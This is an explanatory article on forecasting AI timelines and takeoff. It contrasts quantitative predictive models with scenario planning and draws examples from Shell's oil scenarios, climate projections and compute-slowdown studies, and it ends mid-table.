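# Predictive models and scenario analysis in forecasting AI timelines and takeoff

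## What predictive models and scenarios are

AI forecasters try to predict when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and how it will develop from there. Their two main methods are quantitative models, which turn data and assumptions into dates and probabilities, and scenarios, which are accounts of how the future could unfold, usually written in sets. Economists and ecologists used predictive models long before AI forecasters did, and American military planners developed the modern scenario in the 1950s to think about nuclear war.

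### Timelines and takeoff

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability. The date depends heavily on the level chosen. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. (The research organisation RAND published their review; language models drafted most of its text and the human authors checked it.) The median estimate gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of human labour, the median date was 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones sound almost alike. Forecasters also differ on which event they are dating. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because the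 computer scientist may mean the first such system inside a laboratory while the economist is thinking about the whole economy.

Takeoff is the course and speed of AI progress from roughly human-level ability in AI research to far beyond it. It might last months or decades. A forecaster can expect human-level AI soon but a slow takeoff, because running experiments and building chip factories take time however clever the researcher is. It is just as coherent to expect human-level AI to arrive late and takeoff to be fast.

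The two questions also rest on different evidence. Before the milestone, people do most of the research, and forecasters can extend measured trends. After it, AI systems do the research and each improvement may speed up the next, but nobody has data from such a period. The questions overlap somewhat, because AI that does even part of the research will bring the milestone closer, but their answers matter to different decisions. Legislators need a timeline to judge how soon a law must be ready, and a takeoff forecast to judge whether governments could still react after seeing the first human-level system.

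### The parts of a predictive model

A small example has all the parts. The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. In December 2025 the evaluation organisation METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, as Sarma and colleagues note. Suppose a modeller wants to know when the best systems will reach 160 hours, about a month of work. The simplest model is

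H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H is the time horizon after t months, H₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the number of months it takes to double. Going from 5 hours to 160 is a 32-fold increase, or five doublings, so the answer is 5d months.

The starting value of five hours is the model's *state*. The form of the equation, steady doubling, is its *structure*, and the doubling time d is a *parameter*. For illustration, a modeller who doesn't know d exactly might give a 25% chance to four months, 50% to six and 25% to eight. The model then returns August 2027, June 2028 and April 2029 with those same weights, and these weighted dates are the *output distribution*. Real models do the same with thousands of draws and more parameters.

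A *driver* is an outside influence that the analysis takes as given. The equation above has an implicit one, because the doubling time d presumably depends on companies spending more on computing every year. If spending stopped growing and d rose to twelve months, the date would slip to December 2030. The modeller has to supply the reason spending would stop growing, because the model doesn't include one.

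A model's structure can matter as much as any number in it. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, five doublings take about 25 months instead of 30, a modest change. But even infinitely many doublings would take only 60 months in total, so the time horizon in this version reaches infinity at the end of 2030, which no value of d in the first equation could produce.

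In *Scenario Planning*, the ecologists Peterson, Cumming and Carpenter (2003) define a prediction strictly, as a probability distribution for named quantities at a named time, conditional on the present state and on stated assumptions about drivers. The distribution must include the measured uncertainty in the parameters and the measured probability that the model itself is correct. The toy model fails the last requirement because it puts all its weight on one equation. According to the paper, ecologists mostly ignored this requirement too, and when someone did evaluate the uncertainty rigorously, the forecast usually spread its probability over an enormous range of very different outcomes.

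Such a distribution is useful to someone with a defined choice and known stakes, whose decision depends on the probabilities. Suppose a government can spend $3 million now on a testing centre that will save it $10 million if the one-month mark arrives before 2028, and nothing otherwise. Under the model, the chance of that is 25%, so the expected saving is $2.5 million and the centre isn't worth building. If the chance were 35%, the expected saving would be $3.5 million and the centre would be worth building.

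### The parts of a scenario set

Peterson and colleagues define a scenario as a structured account of a possible future. A scenario set consists of several internally consistent scenarios designed to differ on the uncertainties that matter most to a decision.

The scenarios in a set share the same *predetermined elements*, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, and whose consequences are still to come. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which high water will predictably reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. In AI, chips already ordered and data centres already under construction are reasonable candidates.

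The stories differ in a few *critical uncertainties*, which have large effects and which the planners can neither settle nor control. Wack's first attempt, for the French arm of the oil company Shell, used two: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would keep its restrictive oil regime or liberalise it. Combining these gave four scenarios, which weren't much help because the obvious uncertainties led to obvious and conflicting strategies. Wack came to think the main task was to study the uncertainties until some of them turned out to be predetermined.

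Scenarios also have a *point of divergence*, where a confident forecast stops being possible and the stories split. Until then, they all follow the same ordinary forecast. The split may come years from now in a stable industry, or almost immediately in a fast-moving one.

The last element is a set of *signposts*, observable events that planners name in advance to help them tell which scenario is unfolding. Sarma and colleagues propose two for AI: systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They argue that if either happens, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios.

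Peterson and colleagues recommend building a set of scenarios through a series of workshops. The group agrees on a question, surveys the system and the outside forces on it, and picks two or three uncertainties. It then writes the stories, preferably three or four, since two rarely broaden anyone's thinking and more than four confuse people. The group tests the stories mainly by taking each actor's position and checking whether that actor would behave as the story requires. For example, talking to a region's residents may show that a story in which everyone leaves is implausible.

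The assumptions within a scenario also need to be consistent with each other. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn et al., 2019) describes a town planning a heating network before an election that a green party might win. A green win would raise both carbon taxes and renewable subsidies, so a scenario that raised only one would mislead the town. Planners can keep track of such links by hand when they have only a few scenarios to write.

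The last step is to test existing plans against every scenario and look for those that work in all of them. A government using scenarios to assess the testing centre would ask how useful the centre would be in each future, and whether it could start with a small one and expand when a signpost appeared. It wouldn't need a probability such as 25% to do that. This method suits people who face a long commitment, have little control over their surroundings and don't trust anyone's probabilities.

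### Four kinds of "forecast"

People use the terms inconsistently, both in AI and in other fields. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) found that scholars of the future openly admit their confusion about what a scenario is. Climate scientists, for instance, use the word for different sets of assumptions fed into one model, and Peterson and colleagues would call the results projections. AI writers tend to call everything a forecast. Four things need separate names, and the time-horizon example can illustrate each.

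| Kind of work | What its author offers | Example | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A probability distribution over what will happen | A 25% chance of a one-month time horizon before 2028 | Over many such predictions, outcomes don't match the stated probabilities |
| Projection | A model's output under stated assumptions about drivers | If spending goes flat, December 2030 | The assumptions hold and the result still differs |
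| Scenario set | Several futures that differ on what matters most to a decision | One future with rising spending, one with a chip shortage, one with strict licensing | Events catch planners out in a way that none of the stories prepared them for |
| Scenario forecast | One detailed future, as the author's best or near-best guess | A month-by-month story in which a company reaches the mark in spring 2028 | Events depart from the story |

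The projection is the easiest form to misread, because without its "if" it sounds like a prediction. The scenario forecast is the least like the other forms, but it has drawn the most attention in AI, through *AI 2027*, a story the AI Futures Project published in 2025. A single story gives no probabilities to calculate with and no second future in which to test a plan, but it does provide detail, because its author has to say who does what, and when.

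### From nuclear war to oil to AI

Herman Kahn gave this benefit of detail as one reason for writing scenarios. Kahn was a strategist at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force. *Scenario success criteria* (Bradfield, 2012) traces the method to the combination of computers, game theory and military demand for war-game simulations at RAND in the 1950s. Kahn thought that military planning relied on wishful thinking, and wrote scenarios of an accidental nuclear war to show this. The work was kept secret from the public until Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* appeared in 1960. A year later Kahn founded the Hudson Institute and turned to social forecasting and public policy.

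Kahn and Anthony Wiener gave one of the earliest definitions of a scenario in 1967. They described it as a hypothetical chain of events that shows how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* states explicitly that scenarios are not predictive devices. It also warns against considering only the most likely scenario, because events have repeatedly unfolded in ways that most observers would have found implausible beforehand.

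Pierre Wack brought the method into business. In 1965 Shell had introduced a six-year planning system based on the assumption that the oil market would keep growing. Longer-range internal studies suggested that it couldn't. Wack's team drew up four scenarios for Shell's top managers, who found nothing in them to act on. The planners then compared each oil-producing country's reserves with its ability to spend the income. Wack writes that no country had both ample oil and ample use for the money. Producers would therefore limit output sooner or later, so the planners could treat a limit as a predetermined element, with only its date uncertain.

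In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the first, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation. The second was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One of its members, the team's "three-miracles" scenario, depended on huge oil finds in every region at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity.

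The crisis came in the autumn of 1973, two years early. According to Peterson and colleagues, Shell adapted much faster than its competitors and later became the second-largest oil multinational. The story has been the standard example used to promote scenario planning ever since, but it deserves some caution because it is one company's experience and much of it comes from the people who ran the exercise. Wack claims less than many admirers do, and reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them. He concluded that the aim had to be to change how managers saw the world, rather than to produce a well-made document. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) read the case the same way in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*. They write that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less brilliant, but senior leaders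 owned them and they had far more effect. According to an article in Harvard Business Review (2013), prediction was never really the purpose.

Some scenario planners kept using probabilities. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning*, sort scenario methods into three schools. The Shell approach became the *intuitive-logics* school, which relies on discussion and causal reasoning and usually attaches no numbers to its scenarios. A *probabilistic* school developed alongside it. In trend-impact analysis, one of that school's two techniques, analysts extrapolate a historical series, list unprecedented events that could change the trend, and adjust the extrapolation using experts' estimates of how likely and how large each event's effect is.

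The other technique, cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised at RAND in 1966, adds the links between events. If the green party in the earlier example has a 40% chance of winning, and a carbon tax has a 60% chance after a win and 10% after a loss, the tax's overall probability is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%. The election result then moves that probability to 60% or 10%. A third school, in France, began with hopeful visions of the country's future for public planners and later mixed intuitive and computer-based methods. Scenario methods have therefore long included quantitative ones, so the use of numbers alone doesn't distinguish models from scenarios.

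Surveys that Bradfield cites found that by 1981 nearly half of the thousand largest American industrial firms were using scenarios. The typical user was a large company that planned ten or more years ahead in an industry such as oil, aerospace or power generation, where a bad investment is hard to undo.

In a series of posts in 2014, Vipul Naik argued that scenario analysis suited a subject as uncertain as AI better than quantitative forecasts with specific dates. Naik was reviewing forecasting methods under contract to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Naik knew of no formal, Shell-style scenario analysis of general AI, only books and debates that could loosely count as one. Others have since adopted the method by name. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, which describes how the research group Convergence Analysis approaches the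 risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, defines scenario planning as evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. It recommends the method as a complement to forecasting, partly because the method helps to find questions worth forecasting.

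## Uncertain drivers and uncertain dynamics

Models that follow a system through time differ a great deal in their details, but most share one form:

next state = f(present state, drivers; parameters)

Here f is the model's structure, such as steady doubling in the time-horizon example. Drivers can take new values at every step, while the parameters stay fixed. Structure and parameters together describe the system's *dynamics*.

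A forecaster may be unsure of the present state, the drivers, the parameters or the form of f. Peterson and colleagues allow for all four in their definition of a prediction. The resulting errors grow in different ways. Suppose a modeller starts from a time horizon of five hours and expects it to double every six months. If the true starting horizon is only two and a half hours, every forecast date is one doubling time, or six months, too early, however distant the target. If the true doubling time is nine months, the forecast is three months too early for a target one doubling away, and 30 months too early for a target ten doublings away. A wrong equation can fit the data for years and then give a completely different kind of answer from the correct one. An unforeseen change in a driver causes no error until it happens, and after that it usually acts like a wrong parameter.

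Drivers and parameters are easy to confuse because both enter the equation as numbers. *Identifying uncertainties in scenarios and models of socio-ecological systems* (Rounsevell, Arneth and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them by whether the number depends on the scenario. Population size is a driver because it differs between high-growth and low-growth scenarios, while a rate constant in the model's equations is a parameter because it stays the same in both. By this test, the doubling time of the time horizon combines a driver and a parameter, since it reflects both how fast companies raise their spending and how efficiently that spending turns into better AI. A modeller has to separate the two to predict what happens if spending slows.

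### Emissions and physics

Climate scientists can make this separation unusually cleanly, because people decide how much greenhouse gas to emit and physics determines how much the planet then warms. Modellers draw up several paths for future emissions and run the same models on each, without trying to predict which path people will choose.

Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, measured how much each kind of uncertainty contributes to the total. They divided the variance in projected temperature, T, into three parts:

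T = M + I + S

S is scenario uncertainty, the spread between the average results for different emissions paths. M is model uncertainty, the spread between models given the same emissions. I is internal variability, which arises because the climate is chaotic, so two almost identical starting states soon drift apart. To estimate it, the team used seven models, each of which climate centres had run between 16 and 100 times with different starting conditions. S therefore reflects uncertainty about the drivers, M about the form of f, and I about the present state. M also includes parameter uncertainty, which can't be separated out because the archive contains no systematic set of runs that vary each model's parameters.

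In projections of global temperature averaged over a decade, internal variability is an important source of uncertainty at first. Differences between models then dominate until about 2050, after which the choice of emissions path matters most. Better science can in principle shrink M, since models disagree only because they are imperfect, but it can't shrink S. The emissions paths are what-if assumptions with no probabilities attached. Lehner and colleagues point out that this doesn't make them equally likely. Averaging across them doesn't make sense either, and an earlier version of the analysis drew criticism because its diagram seemed to present such an average as the best estimate.

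Separating drivers from dynamics also makes it possible to grade an old projection fairly. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970, with observations. Ten matched on temperature alone, and 14 matched on the amount of warming for a given change in *forcing*, the shift in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. Two of the projections that James Hansen's group published in 1988, for instance, overestimated warming over time, mainly because the assumed forcing was too high.

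Several models from the 1970s had the opposite problem. They matched the observed temperatures even though their response to forcing was at or above the high end of what observations support. They left out the time the deep ocean takes to absorb heat, but they also included no influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. A model of AI progress could similarly predict the right date by assuming too little investment and too much progress per dollar. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, shows old projections against both time and forcing in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

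This way of grading assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which breaks down when the real path differs greatly from the assumed one. Hansen's group had also run a low scenario in which forcing stayed roughly constant after 2000, and that projection failed the test although it came from the same model.

### Four combinations and their methods

Foresight4Food, an initiative that promotes long-range thinking about food systems, classifies forecasting methods by how uncertain the key drivers are and how well people understand the system's causes and effects. It puts forecasts where both uncertainties are low, speculation where both are high, and scenarios in between. A four-cell grid is more useful because unknown drivers and unknown dynamics need different remedies.

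| | Known dynamics | Unknown dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **Known drivers** | A predictive model with probabilities. Example: when high water will reach Benares after rain on the upper Ganges | Rival models, weighted by evidence, and experiments to decide between them. Example: how far AI assistance speeds up research in a laboratory with a fixed computing budget |
| **Unknown drivers** | Projections from one model under several assumptions about the drivers. Example: warming under high and low emissions | A scenario set that varies both, with signposts and plans that work across the set. Example: the world economy twenty years after human-level AI |

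Dynamics or drivers count as "known" here if the remaining doubt about them wouldn't change the decision. When the dynamics are known but the drivers aren't, a modeller can offer only projections, and the reader has to judge which assumptions will hold. LTER, a network of long-term ecological research sites, warns that forecasting may be impossible even for an ecosystem that scientists understand well, because nobody can predict what people will do to it.

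When the drivers are known but the dynamics are not, an experiment is the first thing to try. Peterson and colleagues recommend ordinary scientific methods where researchers can manipulate the system, and scenario planning where uncertainty is high and manipulation is difficult or impossible. A laboratory, for example, can give half its researchers an AI assistant and compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment on a whole economy, but modellers can at least run many versions of a model to explore possible outcomes.

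An extreme assumption about a driver can also move a forecast from one cell to another by turning known dynamics into unknown ones. Rounsevell and colleagues note that simple models fitted to past trends may work well within the range of conditions they were fitted to, but badly in scenarios far outside it. A model fitted to years of rising AI spending may be reliable if spending rises a little more slowly, but its data include no year in which spending collapsed.

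### What a "scenario" varies

The literature disagrees on whether scenarios should describe drivers or dynamics. In *What are scenarios and models?*, the intergovernmental biodiversity body IPBES uses scenarios mainly to describe how drivers, including policies, might change. It uses models to describe how the parts of the system relate to each other and to work out each scenario's consequences for nature and people.

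Jay Forrest, a system dynamics consultant, proposes almost the reverse in *System Dynamics, Alternative Futures, and Scenarios*. System dynamics represents a system as stocks, flows and feedback loops. Forrest would call varying a model's parameters *sensitivity analysis* and reserve *scenario analysis* for alternative structures. In Forrest's experience, clients' models almost always contain the mechanisms of the past. Changing the numbers can show where such a model might break, but gives little idea of what would replace it. Forrest therefore goes through the model's assumptions one by one, asking what would make each invalid and whether that could happen. This needn't produce a new model, and Forrest thinks clients often gain most from simply learning where their existing one stops applying.

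Suppose a ministry commissions a set of AI scenarios. A modeller who follows IPBES's usage would vary the chip supply, spending and regulation, and run every combination through one model of AI progress. The results would be easy to compare. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* likens such scenarios to the treatments in an experiment, which differ in only one or a few factors. But if the model is wrong about, say, the effect of AI on research, all the scenarios will share the error, and the spread between them will not reveal it.

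A modeller who follows Forrest might write one scenario in which computing power limits AI research and another in which plentiful AI researchers make up for the shortage. These are rival hypotheses about how the world works. The ministry can't choose between them by changing policy, and evidence should eventually favour one. Leaving out probabilities is therefore harder to justify here than for emissions paths, which depend on choices people have yet to make.

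### A target twelve doublings away

Suppose, for example, that a target is 12 doublings of the time horizon away. The uncertain driver is spending on computing. The first doubling takes four months if spending grows quickly and eight if it grows slowly. The dynamics are also uncertain. The time per doubling may stay constant, or it may fall by 5% after each doubling, perhaps because better AI helps to build the next AI.

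If the first doubling takes d months and the time stays constant, the wait is 12d. If it falls by 5% each time, the wait is

d + 0.95d + 0.95²d + … + 0.95¹¹d = d × (1 − 0.95¹²) / 0.05 ≈ 9.2d

| | Constant time per doubling | Time falls 5% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast spending growth (d = 4)** | 48 months | 37 months |
| **Slow spending growth (d = 8)** | 96 months | 74 months |

A forecaster can state the row conditionally, with the target expected in 37 to 48 months if spending keeps growing quickly. Readers can judge whether the condition holds by watching budgets and chip orders, and a large investor or a government can help determine whether it does.

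Whether doublings speed up is a fact about AI research, not something anyone can choose. A forecast of "if doublings speed up, 37 months" is of little use to readers who don't know whether they will, so the forecaster also has to estimate the probability from evidence. With fast spending growth and a 30% chance that doublings speed up, the forecast would be a 30% chance of about 37 months and a 70% chance of 48.

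Evidence that could distinguish the two hypotheses accumulates slowly. With fast spending growth, the second doubling takes 3.8 months under one and 4 under the other, and no current measurement of time horizons could detect that difference of about six days. By the sixth doubling the gap is nearly a month, but shrinking doubling times still wouldn't settle the question, because companies that raised their spending faster and faster would produce the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, a modeller needs periods in which spending and progress moved differently.

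In this example, the dynamics become more important as the target gets further away. Slow spending doubles the wait whether the target is 12 or 40 doublings away. The 5% speed-up shortens the wait by less than a quarter at 12 doublings but by more than half at 40, from 160 months to about 70 with fast spending. This is the opposite of the climate case, where the driver dominates in the long run.

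### Disagreement about the state

Forecasters may also agree on the dynamics but disagree about the present state. This possibility came up in the comments on Katzke's *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*. Katzke had discussed a study in which Kilian and colleagues described the future of AI with 14 variables. The variables' possible values could combine in more than 15 million ways, so the team surveyed experts and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four scenarios. Katzke argued that these scenarios could predict the future only as well as the expert forecasts behind them.

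A commenter disagreed, arguing that experts might dispute whether today's methods are enough to reach human-level general AI, yet largely agree on what follows from each answer. If the methods are enough and computing trends hold, it could plausibly arrive in five to ten years. If they aren't, the date could fall anywhere between about 2040 and 2100. Each scenario would then contain a conditional forecast that most experts accept, and someone could add the probabilities later. Scenarios built this way might well predict better than the experts' direct forecasts. If half the experts believe each answer, for example, the midpoint of their dates may fall between the two ranges, when neither group expects human-level AI to arrive.

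Katzke accepted the principle but doubted that experts agree on enough of the dynamics. Fourteen variables form 91 pairs, and experts would have to agree on how the variables in each pair are related. Katzke wanted to see data on whether experts' conditional forecasts converge. Surveys had also found that AI experts' answers change with the wording of the question, so even real agreement might be hard to detect. Conditional questions may be less affected.

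The figure of 91 probably overstates the difficulty, since the variables in many of the pairs will have little to do with each other. But it also leaves out interactions among three or more variables. The commenter's own example needs agreement on very few relations, and the argument is most convincing for scenario sets like that, which depend on one or two disputed facts.

### Drivers that become part of the system

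AI forecasters usually treat investment as a driver. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show what they can learn by doing so. They assume that an AI model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that computing power is the only thing limiting the experiments. Growth in computing power then feeds both factors. From 2019 to 2025 computing power and time horizons each grew at a steady rate, and under these assumptions the two rates must be proportional:

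future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past computing growth) × future computing growth

If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. The team applied this to OpenAI's projections of its computing costs up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the date on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

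As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training computation. Time horizons rose with computation roughly as the theory requires over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They don't regard this as decisive. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer.

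The 2033 date is a projection in the strict sense, since it holds only if spending follows the assumed path. Assuming a path is reasonable while the money comes from outside AI, such as from venture capital or the profits of an older business. Once AI revenue pays for the computing, investment depends on how good the AI is. Better models earn more money, which buys the computing power to make still better models, and a disappointing model has the opposite effect. OpenAI's cost projections presumably rest on the revenue it expects, so a modeller who takes them as given also adopts an unstated forecast of AI progress.

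Revenue would also correlate the rows and columns of the twelve-doublings table. If doublings speed up, more money comes in and spending grows faster. This correlation makes the 37-month and 96-month cases more likely and the mixed cases, at 48 and 74 months, less likely. A forecaster who treated the rows and columns as independent would understate the range of outcomes.

Research labour can move from outside the system to inside it in the same way. Whitfill and colleagues leave it out of their main model but add human researchers in an appendix. OpenAI's staff had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. If hiring continued at that pace while growth in computing power halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model, so omitting researchers makes little difference to the result. A forecaster can treat human headcount as a driver and estimate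 it from hiring plans.

That no longer works when AI systems do the research. The supply of labour then depends on how capable the systems are and how many copies the available computers can run, both of which are part of the system's state. According to the paper, its model applies only while computing power remains the bottleneck. It would fail in a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without extra hardware. Takeoff models are largely attempts to write equations for this feedback. The change can be gradual, because AI can take over research one task at a time, and for a while labour will be partly a driver and partly a product of the system.

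A government pause on AI development is harder to classify because the answer depends on why the government acts. If a new administration stops large training runs to keep an election promise that had little to do with recent AI systems, the pause is a driver. If it acts because an AI system caused a serious accident, the pause is a result of AI progress, and a complete model would have to produce the pause as an output.

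Climate researchers have tried to build a model of that kind. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) models public opinion, climate policy and emissions instead of assuming them. The model includes eight feedbacks. In one, people who notice unusual warmth may become more supportive of climate policy. In another, early policies create industries that lobby for more. The results of 100,000 runs fell into five clusters, with warming in 2100 between 1.8 °C and 3.6 °C.

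This turns uncertainty about policy into uncertainty about parameters, such as how strongly political institutions favour the status quo. Historical data could only partly narrow these down. There is far less historical data for modelling AI pauses, so it is often more sensible to keep a pause as a driver and state it as a condition.

A scenario's condition still has to be consistent with the rest of the scenario. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the emissions scenarios for the next round of international climate modelling, all of which leave out the effects of climate change on society. The researchers acknowledge that this omission matters most in the high-warming scenarios, where the damage would be greatest. An AI scenario that leaves out political reaction has the same weakness. The assumption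 is least believable when progress is fastest, because that is when AI is most likely to alarm people.

Climate scientists have also changed what their models take as given and what they calculate. Earlier scenario experiments gave the models a path for the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide. Sanderson et al. (2024), in *The need for carbon-emissions-driven climate projections in CMIP7*, objected that this left out a dominant source of uncertainty about meeting the Paris Agreement, because land and sea absorb some of what people emit and nobody knows exactly how much they will absorb in future. In CMIP7, the new round of experiments, most runs will start from emissions and calculate the concentration. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect this to widen the range of results, even though the models will include more of the relevant science.

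Whether something counts as a driver depends on which system is being forecast. A rival's new model is a driver in a forecast about one company, but part of the dynamics in a forecast about the industry. Foresight4Food calls a development external if the relevant decision-makers can't affect it. By that test, export controls on chips are external for a start-up and internal for the government that sets them.

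Whether a modeller can treat something as a driver also depends on the length of the forecast. Companies have already fixed most of their budgets and placed most of their chip orders for the next six months, so a six-month forecast can safely take both as given. Over ten years, AI revenue can affect spending, AI researchers can affect labour, and the political response to AI can affect regulation. A ten-year model that treats spending, labour and regulation as drivers is therefore likely to leave out the most important feedbacks.

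## Conditions under which a predictive model can be relied on

A ten-year model of AI progress will produce a date even if it leaves out the most important feedbacks or many of its parameters are guesses. Readers therefore need a way to judge the date before they know whether it was right. No single source gives a complete list of what to check, so the five conditions below are drawn from several.

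1. *A measurable target.* Observers can measure what the model forecasts and agree afterwards on whether it happened. The RAND analysts Hodges and Dewar required this of any situation that a model could describe with high confidence, and Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, applied their test to energy forecasts.
2. *Known drivers.* The modeller knows the outside influences, can forecast them, or states them as assumptions. This comes from the definition of a prediction by Peterson and colleagues.
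3. *A stable structure.* The equations will still hold over the whole period and range of conditions that the forecast covers. Hodges and Dewar ask for constancy over time, and also under changes in conditions that the model leaves out.
4. *Measurable parameters.* Data can pin down the numbers in the equations. Hodges and Dewar ask for data that are both ample and accurate.
5. *A track record.* Someone has checked the method's past forecasts against outcomes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built their whole study of technology costs around such a check.

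Few models meet all five conditions completely, and how much that matters depends on the decision. A two-year error might ruin next year's budget but might not matter to someone planning a 30-year building. In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, Bigelow and Davis (2003) ask whether a model represents the world adequately for its purpose. They find this fairly easy to establish when the model rests on settled theory and reliable data, but the military planners they advise often have neither.

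### How each condition can fail

A probability can be checked only if its target is clearly defined. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance of "human-level AI" by 2030. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system better than people in 80% of domains could be very close to that target or very far from it, depending on what the last 20% contains. Two honest observers in 2030 might therefore disagree about whether the target had been reached. The modeller can usually switch to something measurable, such as a one-month time horizon, and the model is still useful for predicting that. But a separate argument, with its own uncertainty, is then needed to connect the measurable target to the outcome people care about. The choice of target can also determine whether prediction is possible. Scientists can predict that snowflakes will form but not what structure they will have, an example van der Leeuw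 gives in *Looking Forward to the Future*.

If a modeller neither knows how the drivers will change nor states an assumption about them, the result depends on a hidden guess. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler wrote in *The Climate Brink* that few energy forecasters anticipated the wars in Ukraine and Iran, both of which he expects to have an enormous effect on the energy mix. When drivers can't be predicted, a model can still produce a projection, a result that holds only under stated assumptions. Running the model under several assumptions shows how much the unknown driver matters. If the forecast date moves by only two months between the lowest and highest plausible spending, the modeller can offer a prediction after all. Stating the assumptions is especially important for policy, because Peterson and colleagues find that people outside science often take a prediction to be something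 that will happen whatever they do.

A wrong structure is harder to notice. Oreskes (1994) argues in *Verification Validation and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that a proposition can be proved true only in a closed system, and the real world isn't one. In Oreskes's example, someone sincerely promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person isn't at home, because the promise didn't cover everything that could happen.

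In the 1970s, dozens of forecasters estimated how much energy the United States would use in 2000. The actual figure, 105 exajoules, was at the very bottom of their range and lower than almost any of them had thought plausible. According to Craig and colleagues, a key reason was that forecasters failed to foresee how far the economy could respond to the oil embargoes by using energy more efficiently. The forecasters also understated their uncertainty, which is easy to do when the error bars come from the same equations as the forecast.

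A model with a doubtful structure is still useful for *exploratory modelling*, running a model under many assumptions to see what could follow, without treating any single run as the prediction. A modeller might try five different equations for the effect of AI on research and find that progress accelerates in only two of them. This shows which assumptions acceleration depends on, but not how probable it is. A model may also explain something it can't predict. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, gives the example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but can't predict when and where the next one will strike.

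Even a correct equation is of little help if nobody knows the values of its inputs. Models of groundwater need the porosity and conductivity of rock that nobody has fully surveyed, so Oreskes describes their data as always incomplete. Some AI models need an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, and Sarma and colleagues report that such estimates span orders of magnitude. Suppose experts can only narrow the computing power needed for some milestone to a range of six orders of magnitude, and the available computing power quadruples every year. Crossing that range takes about ten years, so the milestone's date is uncertain by that much, and neither a precise growth rate nor more detail about chip prices would reduce the uncertainty.

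A model can still be used for exploration here too, to show which number is most worth measuring. It may also support a one-sided conclusion. If even the highest estimate of the computing power needed gives a date before 2045, a planner can use 2045 as an outer limit, provided the model's structure is sound. Military analysts have worked with unvalidated models for decades. Hodges (1991) judged that most combat models could never be adequately validated, but described six legitimate uses for them in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*. Craig and colleagues, drawing partly on Hodges's work with Dewar, list similar uses for long-range energy models. These include checking that supply and demand figures add up, training executives, and helping specialists from different fields understand each other, but not accurate prediction.

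The track record has to come from outcomes that the modeller didn't use to build the model, because anyone can add parameters until a curve passes through the old data. Without such a record, events given a 25% probability might actually happen 5% or 60% of the time. Even a good record doesn't prove that a model is correct. According to the US National Academies' *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007), critics have argued persuasively that tests can show a complex computational model to be wrong but can never truly validate it. Too few such records exist. Koomey, in *Comparing Hansen et al's 1981 projection of climate change with actual history*, praises a projection that had held up well and remarks that people rarely compare projections with what happened.

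Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who do well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. Modellers can still build a track record by publishing predictions for earlier milestones, or use the track record of forecasts in similar cases. Until they do, their probabilities are best read as informed opinions. Even a good track record only supports forecasts made under similar conditions. For example, ten years of accurate forecasts while people did the research would be weak evidence of accuracy once AI systems do the research.

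### Orbits, climate and costs

Three cases outside AI show how the conditions work in practice.

| | Planetary orbits | Climate projections | Technology costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurable target** | Position at a given time | Global average temperature | Cost per unit, if the product stays comparable |
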